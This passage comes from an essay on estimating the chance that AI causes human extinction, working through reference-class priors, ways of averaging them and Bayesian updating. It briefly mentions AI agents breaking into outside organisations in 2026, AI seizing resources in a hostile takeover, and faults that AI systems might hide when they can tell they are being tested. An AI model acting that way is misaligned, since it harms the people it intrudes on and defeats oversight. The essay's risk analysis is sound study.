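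A better test would be to repair a fault and then look for it in later, more capable systems, under conditions they can't distinguish from ordinary use. Suppose the fault would return 80% of the time if the extinction claim is true and 20% of the time if AI is correctable. Finding it again would favour the extinction claim by a ratio of 4, and not finding it would give a ratio of 1/4. Either result would be stronger evidence than all the incidents so far, at least on the figures in the table.

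## What prior results when the classes are combined?

The evidence about AI itself has probably changed the odds of extinction by only a small factor, so any conclusion still depends heavily on the prior. Freitas-Groff's study of May 2023 is the fullest attempt to calculate a prior from many reference classes instead of asserting one from a single comparison. It won one of two second prizes in a contest for arguments that might change how Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, thought about AI. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that the contest drew 135 entries and that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning ones.

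### Five classes and two kinds of average

The study covers five classes for extinction within fifty years:

| Class | What it measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out after a more capable one arrives | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that an invention causes extinction, given that none has yet | 3.94% | 2.78% |
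| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of an accident that kills eight billion people | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction risks | Chance of extinction from asteroids, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

Freitas-Groff's combined prior ranges from about 0.03% to 4%. The low end comes from the geometric mean of all the classes, 0.032%, and the high end from their arithmetic mean, 3.75%. A geometric mean multiplies n estimates and takes the nth root, so the geometric mean of 1% and 0.01% is 0.1%. He gave more weight to the estimates he found more informative and, across the classes, gave the most weight to newly dominant species and the next most to known extinction risks. He thinks the classes could support any prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how people interpret and combine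 them.

He describes these as chances of extinction by 2070, but in some classes the fifty years start when superhuman AI arrives. Anyone who doubts it will arrive soon should use a lower figure for 2070.

The species estimates start from the loss of about half of all large animal species after humans spread across the world. Other great apes have caused no known extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides that figure by the eight great ape species, which gives 6.25%, and by 450 primate species, which gives 0.11%. The right figure for AI depends on whether a superhuman AI would be more like humans or like a randomly chosen clever animal. People who fear AI think humans are the relevant comparison, so they would object to dividing by 450.

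Freitas-Groff considers product defects and current AI systems the least informative classes. The estimates for defects range from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, to about 1 in 5 billion, the chance of dying from recalled meat. Neither event resembles the end of humanity. For current AI, he fitted curves to the few incidents in which AI had killed people and extended them to eight billion deaths. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test.

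The study also contains slips. The average for species is 6.69% in the summary but 8.24% in the section that explains it. The geometric mean for current AI is higher than the largest estimate listed, which is impossible. The listed maximum is the same for ten years as for fifty, so it was probably copied from the wrong row.

### How much of the inventions figure comes from the data?

Freitas-Groff counted threatening inventions in three ways, and his estimates imply totals of about 7, 9 and 81. The total is 81 if each invention is counted separately and 9 if they are grouped into categories. For the total of 7, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies might plausibly cause extinction, then applied that share to the past.

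The only other input is the half of an imaginary extinction that his Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior adds to the record. A more sceptical forecaster could add a twentieth of one, which amounts to starting from a 5% chance per invention instead of 50%:

| Starting assumption | 7 inventions | 9 inventions | 81 inventions | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 11% | 9.1% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6.3% | 5.0% | 0.61% | 4.0% |
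| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 0.63% | 0.50% | 0.06% | 0.40% |

Using the more sceptical prior cuts the estimate to a tenth of its size, and so does counting 81 inventions instead of 7. We can't tell from history which prior is right. Freitas-Groff calculates that even if each invention had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still survive nine in a row about 1% of the time. He thinks the estimate based on inventions should perhaps be treated as an upper limit, because it ignores humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

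### Which inputs have aged?

The AI figures are the most out of date. The incident data stop in early 2023, before AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026. Those break-ins killed nobody, so they would add to the count of serious incidents without making the extrapolation to eight billion deaths any more reliable. The forecasts of how much of the economy AI will run rely on a 2017 McKinsey report and an April 2023 Goldman Sachs report, both of which predate most of the AI systems that companies now use. Freitas-Groff also used Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of computing power to convert human history into equivalent AI years, but this affects his ten-year estimates more than his fifty-year ones.

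The extinction averages come from a 2023 study of AI, but they are less out of date than one would expect because little of the study is about AI. Its data on extinct animals, asteroids and car recalls are still almost current.

### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff gives two averages, 16% and 26%, for the share of people's present resources that AI would come to control. Both come from a range of 5% to 60%. The arithmetic averages for the individual classes are 6% for newly dominant species, 14% for major inventions, 20% for governments and corporations, and 31% for AI's share of the economy. These averages are much higher than the extinction figures because history contains many examples. Humans use about half of the world's land, and several inventions have transformed society, but none has wiped out humanity.

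The 26% is probably a mistake. It is the geometric average for fifty years, but the same method gives 0.8% for ten years and 3.3% for all time, and the fifty-year figure should fall between them. A misplaced decimal point would explain it, since 2.6% would fit. The estimate for control is higher than the one for extinction under either method. With that correction, the geometric average gives about 2.6% for control and 0.032% for extinction, while the other method gives 16% and 3.75%.

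These figures include resources that AI might manage for people as well as resources it might seize, so they are not the chance of a hostile takeover.

### Three ways to combine the classes

A weighted average of probabilities is right when one class is the correct comparison and nobody knows which. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of resembling a new species and a 50% chance of resembling an asteroid should take half of each class's probability and add the halves. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong essay, defends this method. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with one in a trillion. The essay argues that this is sensible because the possibility that the 10% is right matters far more to a decision than how tiny the other number is.

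The *geometric mean of odds* is an average of orders of magnitude:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

With equal weights, the five arithmetic means in Freitas-Groff's study combine to 2.6% as a weighted average but 0.48% by geometric averaging. His own results differ much more because he also took geometric means within each class. The known extinction risks include the collapse of the vacuum of space, which he puts at 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰ a year. This entry hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but at its stated value it would bring the geometric mean practically to zero. His summary instead treats it as zero and replaces zeros with the smallest other value, so his 0.032% depends partly on that rule.

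The geometric mean makes more sense for combining forecasters than for combining reference classes. One commenter on the LessWrong essay imagined experts who all watch the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts, so extreme forecasts deserve extra weight. The commenter added that, on the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging log odds had consistently beaten averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions. This argument doesn't carry over to reference classes, because an extreme figure there isn't a sign of better information about AI. The figure for asteroids is tiny because asteroids rarely hit the Earth.

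The weighted average is therefore the better of the two for reference classes, although it assumes that one of them is right. AI might resemble several of them in part. A *feature model* allows for this by starting from a baseline and adjusting it for each way in which AI differs:

odds for AI = baseline odds × factor for each feature

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2010) gave similar advice to a reader who asked how to blend two election forecasts. He said it was usually worth building a model of the data instead of looking for the right weights.

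Freitas-Groff's study contains data for one such factor. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. At the midpoints of these ranges, sudden arrival multiplied the odds of extinction by about 11. The continents differed in other ways, though, and a factor for large animals may not apply to people. The feature model makes the best use of evidence, but there are no data for most of AI's features, such as its being designed and tested by people, so those factors would be guesses.

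In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) proposes a compromise: weight several classes by how relevant they seem, then adjust the result using knowledge of the particular case. In his example, a visitor choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and a general liking for Asian food. But if the visitor has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, that fact should override the combined forecast.

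For AI, a prior between about 0.5% and 4% seems the most defensible. The top of the range is close to Freitas-Groff's weighted average, and the bottom allows for a more sceptical view of inventions. The range is a judgment, and someone who rejected the comparisons with species and inventions altogether could reasonably go much lower.

### From prior to posterior

The calculation below uses priors of 0.03% and 4%, the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range of averages, and 0.6%, from the longest list of inventions. It multiplies each prior's odds by a single likelihood ratio for all the evidence specific to AI, including the argument, the testimony and the behaviour of existing systems. For example, a prior of 0.6% is odds of 0.6 to 99.4. A ratio of 5 raises the odds to 3 to 99.4, a probability of 2.9%.

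| Prior | Likelihood ratio of 2 | Likelihood ratio of 5 | Likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.15% | 0.60% |
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 11% |
| 4% | 7.7% | 17% | 45% |

The three ratios are illustrative, not measured. Worried researchers' testimony might justify a ratio between 2 and 10, and the misbehaviour of existing systems a further ratio between 1.2 and 2.3, but these two kinds of evidence overlap, and sceptics' testimony lowers the combined ratio. Someone who finds the sceptics more convincing would use a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.5, for instance, lowers a prior of 4% to 2%.

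The odds in this table depend more on the prior than on the evidence. They rise about 139-fold from the lowest prior to the highest, but only 10-fold from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Two people who disagree about AI risk may therefore gain more from comparing their reference classes than from arguing about the latest incident.

With a weighted average, the result also depends on whether the priors are averaged before or after updating on the evidence. Suppose one class gives a prior of 0.1%, another gives 10%, and both seem equally suitable. Averaging them first gives 5.05%, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises that to about 52%. Updating each one first gives 2% and 69%, which average 35%. The higher figure is correct under the assumptions of a weighted average, because the evidence should also increase trust in the class that made it less surprising. With the geometric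 mean of odds, the order makes no difference.

### When does the prior stop mattering?

The prior doesn't affect a decision when every reasonable prior leads to the same choice. If a cheap safety test is worth doing at any risk above 0.05%, all nine results in the table justify it. If a more expensive measure is worthwhile only above 1%, the choice depends entirely on the prior, because a prior of 0.03% stays below that threshold with every ratio in the table, while a prior of 0.6% always ends up above it. At a threshold of 10%, both the prior and the evidence matter.

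Enough independent evidence can also bring people with different priors closer to agreement. For example, a series of experiments could each test something new about whether a repaired fault returns in more capable AI. If each result were four times as likely if the extinction claim is true as if it is false, three results would raise a prior of 4% above 50%. A prior of 0.03% would take six, only three more.

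A single strong argument can outweigh a long record if people understand the mechanism well. For decades, computer processors kept getting faster at doing one calculation after another, through several changes of technology. That record suggested the trend would continue, but engineers knew that smaller components leaked more current and produced more heat, and the trend broke down in 2004. A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* later looked through the industry's forecasts and found that the industry had warned of the problem well in advance and was accurate about when it might strike. But the commenter found nobody who had predicted that it *would* stop progress, and the industry's targets for chip speed remained far too optimistic until 2007.

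The argument for extinction should get a smaller ratio than the argument about heat did, because the engineers could measure the leaking current and calculate its effects, while nobody can yet measure the aims of a superhuman AI or calculate what they would lead to.

### Stopping at the base rate, or throwing it away

People who stop at the base rate treat all the evidence about AI as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1. This is especially unreasonable when the reference class is poor. *Multitudinous outside views* criticizes people who can't find a good reference class and so use one that doesn't work well. Someone whose only comparison is with asteroids would do better to admit that the prior could be hundreds of times higher.

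The opposite error is to forget the prior after hearing a persuasive argument. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) describes *sequence thinking*, in which a person makes a best guess at each step of one argument and accepts whatever follows. This approach makes the assumptions easy to see, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the single model behind it. In *cluster thinking*, a person considers what each of several perspectives implies about the question.

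Suppose the argument that AI will cause extinction has five steps, and someone gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The argument then implies a 33% chance of extinction. A sequence thinker would adopt that figure. A cluster thinker might give it a weight of 10% and give a prior of 0.6% the remaining 90%, for an estimate of 3.8%. Even that small weight raises the estimate sixfold, so ignoring the argument would be just as wrong as adopting its figure outright. But someone who includes the argument this way shouldn't count it again in the likelihood ratio.

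Dividing a person's final odds by their prior odds shows how strong they must think the evidence is. Going from 0.6% to 60% requires a ratio of about 250. If their only evidence is that an argument convinced them, they must find fewer than one in 250 such arguments convincing when the conclusion is false. A sceptic who accepts a prior of 4% but ends at 0.01% needs evidence that is about 420 times as likely if AI will not cause extinction as if it will. Anyone who can't point to evidence that strong should move back towards the prior.
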